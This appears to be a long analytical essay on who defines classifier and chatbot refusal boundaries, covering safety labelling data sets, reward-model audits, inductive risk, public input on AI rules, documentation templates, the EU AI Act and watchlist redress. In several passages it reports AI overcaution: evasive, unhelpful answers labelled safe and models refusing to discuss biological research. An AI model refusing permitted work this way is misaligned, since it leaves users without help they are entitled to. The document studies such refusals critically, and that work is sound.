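*BeaverTails* (2023) presents a public data set that keeps harm separate from helpfulness. Crowdworkers check each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm and label the pair safe or unsafe. They then rank alternative answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can decide later how much helpfulness to give up to reduce harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that a harmful request followed by a refusal can count as safe in *BeaverTails*, whereas many moderation data sets flag the request itself.

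The crowdworkers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness rankings. They would have agreed on about 50% of either by guessing. People may find it easier to judge whether an answer is unsafe under a given definition than which of two answers is more harmful, particularly when both are safe or both are unsafe.

An evasive answer can still be labelled safe. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) estimates, using an automatic classifier, that 19% of the exchanges labelled harmless were unhelpful. The estimate warrants some caution because the same audit puts the harmless share of the data at 55%, while *BeaverTails* puts it at about 45%.

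### Anthropic's constitution as a source of labels

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith mostly explain their reasons and leave Claude to weigh them, because fixed rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. One of their examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, which is close to what the 2022 models did. They worry that a model trained on this rule could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. They also deny that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

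They keep seven absolute prohibitions, including one on giving serious help to people who want to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Even these leave some borderline cases open, since someone has to decide how much help is "serious".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026, PDF edition) suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same borderline request. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can explain what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most users mean harm. This reasoning follows the threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*) but doesn't assign numbers to it.

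Claude also helps turn the constitution into labels. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use these to train later models. If Claude misreads a vague passage, the next model may learn the mistake. Anthropic can correct this by amending the text, but Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve changes.

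### Whose judgements reward models reproduce

When labellers disagree, a single reward score does not show who gave which label. Two data sets preserve this information. DICES, released in 2023, contains many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations, along with details of each rater's background, so researchers can compare what different groups consider unsafe. PRISM, released in 2024, links people's feedback on their conversations with language models to characteristics such as age, religion and region.

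In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven open reward models using PRISM and American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The models resembled some groups significantly more than others, and were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Ranking the groups by similarity to each model gave a fairly consistent order across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

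How close the overall match was depended more on the model than on the group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But these scores measure agreement on opinions, and two people who agree about politics may still disagree about when a chatbot should refuse.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked more directly at safety judgments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, people had chosen the answer that followed the principles less well in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed. Two reward models trained on this data did the same in 22% to 23% of cases, so they reproduced much of the labellers' departure from the principles.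 The researchers treated GPT-4o's reading of the principles as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be GPT-4o's.

When principles conflicted, the labellers tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often the labellers and each model favoured them, then counted the pairs of principles that the labellers' and the model's rankings ordered differently. The two trained reward models differed from the labellers on 14% and 21% of pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 differed on 35% to 53% when they judged the same answers. Newer models may be closer to the labellers, but a developer who replaces human labellers with an AI shouldn't assume that the boundary will stay where it was.

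Some of a reward model's judgments may not come from the labellers. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it inherits some of that model's values. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores for different one-word answers. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. In an earlier test, a Llama-based model preferred "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one preferred "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

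Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable. An audit of the labellers and their instructions could therefore miss part of what determines the scores. The test used one-word answers, so it does not show that the choice of base model changes which requests a chatbot refuses.

### Whether a ranking has a positive class

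Arguably, a reward model has no positive class, because it only ranks answers. Adding 10 points to every score would not change any of its predictions, so no particular score can mean "dangerous". The labellers did not classify the requests either.

But the finished chatbot divides requests into those it refuses and those it answers, and anyone with access can observe this. An auditor can send it each request on a list several times, record the refusals, and calculate precision and recall against a written definition. The two-answer example with β = 0.1 has a threshold, though nobody chose it as one. The chatbot refuses more often than not once the refusal's lead exceeds β ln 4, or 0.139, which corresponds to labellers preferring the refusal only 53.5% of the time.

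The comparison with a classifier has limits. This threshold depends on β as well as the reward model, since the same scores produce 27% refusals with β = 1 and 93.5% with β = 0.1. An auditor therefore has to test the finished chatbot, and retest it if the developer retrains it. A chatbot can also give part of an answer or suggest a safer alternative, which a simple count of refusals would misrepresent.

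The labels are also harder to interpret than a classifier's. A person who marks a post as a threat is judging the post, but a person who prefers a refusal may have thought only that the other answer was inaccurate or badly written. The reward model learns which answer was preferred, but not why. An auditor who sees the resulting refusal cannot tell whether the labellers thought the request was dangerous, or even whether the refusal came from the chatbot's training or from a filter outside it.

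## Who should have the authority to draw the boundary

Labellers, engineers, officials and companies all set part of a classifier's boundary, often without being asked. An old argument in the philosophy of science suggests that drawing the boundary is not a purely technical task, so technical skill alone may not be enough reason to give someone the authority to do it.

### The argument from inductive risk

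Scientists never prove a hypothesis with certainty, so before accepting one they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

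The threshold rule from earlier sections gives the same result. If selling a lethal batch would be 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the manufacturer should be at least 99.9% sure that a batch is safe before selling it. If selling faulty buckles would be only four times as bad as discarding good ones, 80% is enough. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgements as part of their work.

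Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the way scientists classify their data. Her example closely resembles labelling. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, which regulators used to set safety limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had new standards that were supposed to be clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote.

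A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous than it is. After the 1990 review, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules. Hiding which rats had received the most dioxin would not have solved the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in those rats' livers, which showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise. Douglas does not think that values can replace evidence, since wanting a growth to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. But when the evidence is unclear, the pathologist has to choose which mistake to risk.

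Any boundary a classifier uses will put some cases on the wrong side. Which mistakes to accept depends on how much harm each kind does, and weighing those harms is a value judgement. Whoever draws the boundary makes that judgement, whether or not they notice. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies this argument, known as inductive risk, to training data and algorithmic predictions.

The argument applies best to thresholds and borderline labels, because it concerns the risk of getting a fact wrong. Deciding whether a joke *should* count as a threat is a more direct value judgement, because whoever writes the definition is choosing what officials ought to look for rather than establishing a fact.

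### Two equally careful juries

Suppose an airport gives the same 10,000 posts, each by a different person, to two juries and trains the same model on each set of labels. Both juries work carefully and apply their standards consistently. They agree that 20 posts are serious threats and 9,680 are harmless. They disagree about the other 300, which are jokes about attacking the airport. The first jury counts anything that could frighten a reader as a threat, while the second counts a post only if its writer wants people to take it seriously.

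If each model learns its labels perfectly, the first flags 320 people and the second flags 20. Each is 100% accurate against its own jury's labels, so whether the police visit the other 300 people depends on which jury the airport hired. Labelling another million posts would not resolve this difference, because each model would only learn its own jury's view more precisely.

One of the two boundaries may still be better than the other. The High Court's reading of "menacing" supports the second jury, and there are good reasons not to arrest people for jokes. But the law is itself somebody's decision about the boundary, and those reasons are about harm. The airport can't determine which labels to use from how careful the juries were or how accurate the models are.

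### Leaving the decision to whoever uses the score

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This idea is attractive for classifiers because one score can serve several purposes. Chicago's police used the same scores to offer help and to select people for prosecution, and no single cut-off could have suited both.

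Rudner had anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so has already judged the evidence strong enough. This doesn't seem to follow, since people can estimate the chance of rain without considering the consequences of a mistake. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

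Douglas replies, more usefully here, that scientists make many choices before they report a number, and that the people who use the number never see those choices. In the airport's filter, the labels have already determined what the score is a probability of. A security officer who gets a score of 0.6 from the first jury's model can't tell whether the post is probably a threat or probably a joke.

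Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could ask the developers to report separate probabilities for threats, jokes and news reports. That would leave much more of the decision to the officer, but somebody would still have to choose the categories and sort the posts that fall between them.

In 2013 another philosopher, Gregor Betz, defended value-free science by arguing that experts can hedge their claims until hardly any doubt remains about them. A labeller could likewise mark a post as "possibly a threat", much as Qwen3Guard marks some text "controversial". This preserves useful information, but the airport must still decide whether to report the post. If its procedure sends every possible threat to the police, the hedged label has the same effect as a positive one, and whoever wrote the procedure made the value judgement.

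### Whether coercion entitles people to a say

Drawing the boundary involves a value judgement, but that doesn't establish who should make it, since a dictator who drew the boundary alone would be making a value judgement too. The conclusion that the public should take part requires a political premise, such as that a government owes the people it coerces a say in the rules.

The premise is plausible for arrests and flight bans, which people cannot opt out of. It is weaker for chatbots, because a company that won't answer a question about accelerants isn't forcing anyone to do anything, and the user can try a competitor. The case for giving the public a say would be stronger if every large company used the same filter, or if a law required them to.

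Taken strictly, the premise has some awkward results. Very few of the people on the US terrorism watchlist can vote for Congress. The premise also excludes potential victims of an attack, because the list does not coerce them, though they would suffer most if it missed an attacker. Giving a say to everyone *affected* would include them, but it would also include nearly everyone who flies.

A critic might add that terrorists would get a say in the general definition of terrorism, though not in how it applies to their own cases. Burglars often have the same kind of say, because they can vote for the legislature that defines burglary. The premise also doesn't require a referendum on every label. An elected legislature may be enough if its definition is clear enough to decide the disputed categories.

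### Comparing the possible deciders

| Who decides | Relevant knowledge | Accountable to | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Public priorities, but few technical details | Voters | Members may fear looking weak after an attack |
| Agency | Operations and secret intelligence | Ministers, courts and auditors | It gets more blame for a miss than for a false alarm |
| Company | Its own users and systems | Owners, customers and regulators | Revenue, lawsuits and bad publicity |
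| Expert panel | Technical facts about the danger | Whoever appoints it | Members may depend on the industry or agency for work |
| Labellers | The individual cases | Their employer | Speed may pay better than care |
| Affected people | What mistakes do to them | Nobody, unless they elect representatives | They may discount harm to others |
| Individual users | Their own needs and intentions | Nobody | Some want dangerous help |

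The people who know the most, such as the agencies that use the watchlist, are often poorly placed to weigh the harms. Affected people can recognise mistakes that others miss. Speakers of African American English, for example, could have told the labellers that many tweets they marked as offensive were ordinary speech. Labellers see every case, but nobody chose them to represent anyone, and they rarely know what the operator will do with a positive label.

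One answer is to divide the work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies opportunities for collective decisions throughout an AI system's development, starting with whether to build it at all and including which data and training objectives to use. A legislature could decide whether jokes count as threats and roughly how many false alarms are acceptable for each threat found. An agency and its experts could turn that decision into a guideline for labellers to apply.

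Having the legislature draw the boundary only works if it also rules on the adjacent categories, and laws don't always do so. The EU's law on terrorist content, for example, leaves many of the difficult cases to companies and national authorities.

Users are the best judges when both kinds of mistake mainly affect them. Someone who hates swearing can set a strict filter for their own feed without harming anyone else. The same person should not make the final decision on whether their question about nerve agents is dangerous, because the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

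### Letting moderators choose a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a working counterpart to the thought experiment with two juries. In *Jury Learning*, they trained a model to predict how each labeller in a data set would rate a new comment for toxicity. The person running the classifier specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as race, gender and political affiliation. The system then draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's vote and combines the results.

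Jury learning makes it possible to ask whose judgement a classifier reproduces. A conventional model trained on combined ratings predicted Black labellers' ratings less accurately than those of other groups, with an average error of 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Jury learning reduced that error to 0.65. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of them. The original labellers were 74% white. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions about whether a comment was toxic differed from those of the conventional classifier. For the comments whose classification changed, two labellers chosen at random disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with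 37.2% for the rest.

Some of the 13.6% probably came from the new model rather than the new juries. Even when the jury consisted of the people who had labelled a comment, jury learning predicted their average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the conventional model. Running the same model with the moderators' juries and with a jury that matched the original labellers would have isolated the effect of changing the jury.

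The system only predicted the jurors' votes, so the jurors did not deliberate or know about the comments. The authority belonged to whoever chose the jury's composition, and that person could fill the jury with racists. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the composition so that other people can object to it. They also warn that a platform could blame the jury for an unpopular decision, and argue that the platform should remain responsible.

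### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, announced Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that let members of the public propose the rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a constitution. They then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same.

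About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people and usually described what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine areas tested and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. People who talked to both models noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

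The boundary did seem to move in some places. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model appeared to decline political questions more often. Huang and colleagues chose some of the prompts because they expected the models to differ, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice a change.

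The organisers also made choices that affected the result. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They removed statements they considered irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and these conflicts usually determine where a boundary falls. For example, a chatbot whose constitution calls for both helpfulness and safety still has to decide whether to answer a question about household chemicals.

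OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how its chatbots should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in adjacent categories: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

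OpenAI changed some of its rules in response but kept the final decision. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), OpenAI rejected proposals to allow custom political content and erotica because of the risks. It had a reason to be cautious, since participants had judged each answer separately and may not have considered effects on children or the use of tailored messages for mass persuasion. But it did not then ask them about those risks or check that its final proposals matched what they had meant. The 80% figure measures how far people already agreed with the rules, so it does not show how far the boundary moved afterwards.

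In related work using the same prompts, OpenAI asked people to rate features of a possible answer from −10 (something to avoid) to 10. Unlike a simple vote, this records how strongly people feel. Participants could add their own features, but nobody else rated them, so a good suggestion could not gather support.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest trial, which lets people send an AI representative to the discussion. The researchers first had AI agents with invented human backgrounds draft rules for groups of AI systems. The agents agreed on a text at the earliest opportunity every time. The researchers had to make them divide a fixed budget between four priorities to produce lasting disagreement. Agreement on general principles may therefore be weak evidence that people would agree on a boundary.

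In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped set such budgets in three ways and rated their satisfaction out of 10. Satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent to speak for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the policy. Participants didn't define a class or debate with other humans, so the trial is better evidence of whether people would accept the method than of what boundary they would choose.

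In a separate simulation, agents pulled the final budget closer to what the person they represented wanted when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later and using certain models also helped. If a public body used this method to define a threat, people who knew how to instruct their agents could have more say than others.

So far, these experiments have given the public only an advisory role. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that developers have explored public control of AI alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. It also notes that earlier projects funded by OpenAI struggled with frequent shifts in opinion, biased selection of participants and polarising questions.

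### Majorities that choose a broad definition

Giving the public more authority could also make a definition worse. Most people would lose nothing if a filter flagged African American English too often, so a majority might accept those mistakes in return for a quieter website. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as involving "a kind of rule by the majority".

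Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this. They sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares to get the statement's score. Suppose 95% of a group containing two thirds of the participants support a statement, but only 20% of the other group do. Overall support is 70%, but the statement scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, which is below the constitution's cut-off of 0.723.

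The safeguard protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own group. With only two groups, a small minority could end up inside a larger one. The survey company also couldn't balance the sample by race. Reserving seats on a jury protects small groups more directly, though somebody has to choose which groups get seats.

The objection applies to officials and companies as well as the public. Officials wrote the broad criteria behind CalGang and the watchlist, and OpenAI wanted tighter limits on some content than the participants in its study did. Agencies and companies, like majorities, need legal limits on what they can do to minorities.

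### Expertise, secrecy and emergencies

Some boundaries depend on knowledge that few people have. Only a specialist can tell which laboratory methods would help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a complete public list of what a filter blocks could guide an attacker. These are good reasons for specialists to write the detailed guideline and keep parts of it secret, but they don't justify letting specialists decide alone how many vaccine researchers' questions the filter may refuse for each dangerous one it stops. A legislature could debate that ratio in public without describing any of the methods.

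A harder objection is that the right ratio itself depends on secrets, such as how many groups are trying to build a weapon. Legislatures sometimes deal with this by letting a few members see classified material, though voters then have to trust those members. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could discuss information that companies and governments can't share with the public. They haven't tested this, and an agent that must keep a secret cannot fully explain its position to the person it represents. A more basic obstacle is that models sometimes refuse to talk about biological research, which forced the researchers to drop 53 of their 6,000 simulated discussions.

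Emergencies are a reason to give agencies temporary authority. An agency that discovers a new kind of attack can't wait for a public consultation, but it can widen its definition with a change that lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Decisions about individual cases are also more urgent than decisions about general rules. An official may have only minutes to decide about a passenger, but after the attempted airliner bombing of 2009, the US government took more than six months to issue new watchlist criteria, which was long enough to consult people outside the agencies.

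## How to document a class definition

No matter who draws a class boundary, other people can check it only if it is written down in enough detail. One test is to give the written definition and some unfamiliar cases to a person who has never worked on the system, then compare that person's labels with the official ones. A one-sentence definition would probably fail, because labellers given one tend to fall back on their own opinions, as the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests.

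### What the record should contain

For the airport's bomb-threat filter, the record would begin with the construct, perhaps danger to people at the airport, and the rules for including and excluding posts. It would then give a ruling, with a reason, on each adjacent category the team knows about. The entry for jokes might be "Negative, because police visits to joking passengers would do more harm than missing the few threats disguised as jokes." The reason helps readers apply the ruling to cases nobody foresaw and shows what evidence should change it, such as a rise in disguised threats.

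Rules leave gaps, so the record should include real posts from near the boundary, such as Paul Chambers's, with the label each received and why. It should also explain where the labels came from, who the labellers were, how often they disagreed and how the team combined their answers into one label. It should give the threshold and explain how the team weighed false positives against missed cases when setting it. It also needs a dated history of changes that names whoever approved each one. Otherwise an auditor might learn that jokes became positive in March but not who decided this.

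*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for researchers who measure social concepts in text. Its protocol includes criteria for inclusion and exclusion, clear and borderline examples, and a test of whether a score mostly reflects something else, such as topic. When the researchers tried this test on a score for gratitude in online comments, topic features alone explained 78% of the variation. Some overlap is inevitable, since grateful people write "thanks", but a sarcastic thank-you also scored as gratitude. Developers could use the same test to see how far a chatbot filter detects dangerous subjects rather than dangerous requests.

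### What existing templates leave out

Developers have several documentation templates to choose from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every data set come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with datasheets. Data Statements, a template for text data sets, focus on the language variety and the speakers' demographics (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces a one- or two-page summary of a trained model. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides questions about how a team recruits and instructs labellers. In Europe, the AI Act will require some documentation for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what that documentation must contain.

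| Template | Parts of the record it covers | Parts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Purpose, description of the label, labelling process, known errors | Rulings on adjacent categories, threshold, approvals |
| Data Statements | Language and the people behind the text | Rulings, threshold, approvals |
| Model cards | Intended uses, threshold and reasons, version, results by group | Rulings, boundary cases, approvals |
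| CrowdWorkSheets | Exact instructions, labeller pool, disagreement, how answers became labels | Threshold, approvals, and any ruling missing from the instructions |
| Annex IV | Design choices and reasons, labelling procedures, changes to the system | Explicit rulings, boundary cases, approval of the definition |

A datasheet can be complete and still reveal little about where the class boundary lies. Its main question about labels is whether each example has one and what it is. The airport could answer "whether the post is a threat" without saying how it treats jokes. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets to track versions or demonstrate construct validity. When they tested their questions at two technology companies, they found that product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that had their own section, so they moved these into the sections on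 each stage of the work. A team may likewise be more willing to explain its ruling on jokes in its labelling instructions than under a heading about ethics.

The sample model card for Perspective API, the toxicity scorer discussed earlier, has a similar gap. Its one-sentence definition of a toxic comment leaves unclear whether a reclaimed slur counts. The card compares two versions of the model and shows that the first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The template has a place for a threshold, but the card gives none because it uses a performance measure that doesn't depend on one.

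Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The organisers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, expecting them to notice toxicity more readily. They also reject anyone who fails to mark several tweets that the team considers plainly toxic. Both choices suggest that the labellers will mark many borderline tweets as toxic. But the organisers deliberately leave the definition open to interpretation, so a reader would learn who decided what counted as toxic but not exactly what criteria they used.

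### The European requirements and when they apply

The AI Act's documentation duties are broader than any of these templates. Under the current rules in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must manage their design choices, labelling and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of a crime-prediction system would therefore have to consider whether arrests measure crime. Article 11, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires developers to prepare technical documentation before selling a system or putting it into service, and to keep the documentation up to date.

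Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation to include the "main classification choices". A strict regulator could read this as requiring a decision on whether each important adjacent category counts as positive, while a developer might think naming the classes is enough. The people responsible for tests must date and sign their reports, but nobody has to sign the class definition.

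These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments by the European Union, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

| System | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

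Other systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A developer and a regulator might disagree about whether a new class definition changes the design. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Many content filters probably will not need this documentation because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation.

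### A record for Chicago's list

Much about Chicago's Strategic Subject List remains unclear even after years of scrutiny. This record draws on police statements, the RAND evaluation, Posadas's analysis and the Inspector General's advisory.

| Part of the record | What became public | What these accounts leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Risk of being a "party to violence" within 18 months | Whether the main aim was to protect people or find suspects |
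| Inclusion and exclusion | Scores for people arrested in the past four years | Why the released data included 133,474 people with no arrest |
| Ruling on victims | Positive, even if they shot nobody | Why the same class was suitable for prosecution |
| Boundary cases | None | Whether someone who fired in self-defence was an offender |
| Source of labels | Police records | What evidence, beyond an arrest, made someone an offender |
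| Labellers and disagreement | Police officers recorded the incidents | How often officers would have classified an incident differently |
| Threshold | 250 out of 500, according to a spokesman | Which costs justified 250 |
| Versions | At least six, with some changes to the inputs | A full, dated list of changes to the target |
| Approval | The department ran the programme and ended it | Who approved adding offenders to the target |

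The last gap may be the most serious, because adding offenders changed what a high score meant and an outsider can't tell who authorised it. The department could not have completed the record alone, since it did not have the algorithm. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) recommends recording decisions during development because they may be very difficult to reconstruct later.

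### Reporting flags by category

A written rule doesn't show whom a classifier flags in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different groups of people, and operators could do the same for adjacent categories. They would publish the number of flags from each category, along with the classifier's precision when that category is counted as negative and when it is counted as positive. For the worked example with a million people, this report would need only two lines.

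| Classifier | Core people flagged | Adjacent people flagged | Others flagged | Precision if adjacent is negative | Precision if adjacent is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 900 | 1,000 | 979 | 31% | 66% |
| Broad | 900 | 16,000 | 4,895 | 4.1% | 77.5% |

The earlier columns show why the broad classifier could be the wrong choice, even though it looks better in the last one. An agency with several adjacent categories needs separate figures for each, because a reader might accept flagging people who fund a suspect but object to flagging the suspect's relatives.

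An operator can estimate the mix of categories by asking staff to sort a random sample of flags. With 400 flags from the broad list, the estimated share of core people would usually fall within about 2 percentage points of the true 4.1%. Estimating how many core people the classifier misses is much harder. In the example, only about 1 in 9,800 of the people it doesn't flag is core, so even a sample of several thousand might contain none.

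### Whether people complete and read these documents

Most of the evidence about completed documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from the site. Over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but several categories important for transparency appeared in fewer than half.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to convert the pages of 97,940 models into standard inventories. Every inventory had the required fields, but information about limitations and responsible use was often weak or missing. The required fields are only the minimum structure of the file, so their presence shows little about the developers' effort. The software may have missed limitations that developers described in ordinary prose.

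Popular models may have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. This was a keyword check, so it doesn't show whether the sections were any good. Researchers who measure social concepts tend to define them better than they test them. Li and colleagues checked 17 influential papers and judged that 10 defined their concept rigorously and 7 did so partly. None fully ruled out that its measure was tracking something else.

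People who build AI systems often have little incentive or time to document them. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed templates and 22 empirical studies, and found that documentation also fitted poorly into people's normal work. Only 8 of the 37 templates included evidence about how they worked when someone tried them.

Language models could reduce the effort of documenting a definition, but they can't supply reasons that nobody recorded. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the language model left considerably more sections empty when it wasn't given the research paper about the model being documented. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions should make developers think about their choices.

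There is less evidence about how readers use model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analysed 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This suggests that some people consult them when choosing a model, though a download doesn't show that anyone understood the class definition. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. A driver stopped by police because of an algorithm is unlikely to know that a model card exists. We can also learn little from the studies of Hugging Face about police and intelligence agencies, which have stronger reasons for secrecy and may never release their models.

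### Publishing a definition without helping people evade it

Agencies that worry a published definition would help people avoid detection can often publish who counts as positive while keeping secret how the system finds them. For example, smugglers could use a list of suspicious driving patterns to work out which roads to avoid, but they would learn nothing useful from a definition of smuggling.

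The two are harder to separate when the definition consists of outward signs. Gang members who knew that CalGang's old criteria included gang clothing could change their clothes. But such a definition also catches many innocent people, so the public has a particularly good reason to see it. A ruling on an adjacent category can also help evaders. An armed group that knew the 2013 watchlist rules might give an errand to a foreign suspect's brother instead of the suspect's wife, because officials could list the wife without suspecting her of anything.

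Winecoff and Bogen distinguish between documenting a system and publishing the documents. An agency can therefore keep a complete record even if outsiders see only part of it. It might publish the construct, the rulings and the reasons, and put the exact threshold and sensitive boundary cases in a closed annex. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code calculated from the file, to prove later that nobody had rewritten the annex. Any edit would almost certainly change the hash.

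An agency could also give the whole record to an auditor who is free to publish conclusions. Europe's technical documentation works partly this way, because developers prepare it for national authorities. Under the European Union's amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request it through the authority that supervises the market. This approach depends on an auditor with enough staff and independence. The American privacy board that examined the watchlist, for example, was down to one member by April 2026.

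The watchlist shows how much a summary can leave out. The leaked 2013 manual contained much of what a good record needs, including examples of adequate and inadequate evidence and separate rulings for spouses, children, parents and siblings. GAO's short public account of the current criteria mentions exceptions for people associated with suspects, including some US citizens. A suspect's sister can't tell from this account whether the relationship is enough to put her on the list. The government could tell her in one sentence without revealing whom it suspects or how it watches them.

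## How a class definition can be contested and reviewed

A flagged person can claim an error under the definition ("I do not belong in this class") or an error in the definition itself ("this class should not include people like me"). An official who accepts the first complaint corrects one record, but accepting the second requires someone with the authority to change the rule, which also changes the records of many people who never complained.

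Most procedures allow only the complaint that a case doesn't fit the definition, because the officials who run them can apply the definition but not change it. In the example of the two juries, the stricter jury's rule counted 300 joking passengers as threats. If all 300 appealed, a reviewer who applied that rule correctly would reject every appeal, and the airport could truthfully report that it had found no mistakes. A low rate of successful appeals may therefore mean that a classifier is accurate, or that its definition is so broad that hardly any flag can count as an error.

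### Redress for travellers in the United States

People who think the terrorism watchlist has disrupted their travel can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs for the Department of Homeland Security. In GAO's description of the process for US persons, applicants report what happened to them, such as officers repeatedly taking them aside at the border. They usually don't know whether they are on the list, because the government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny it.

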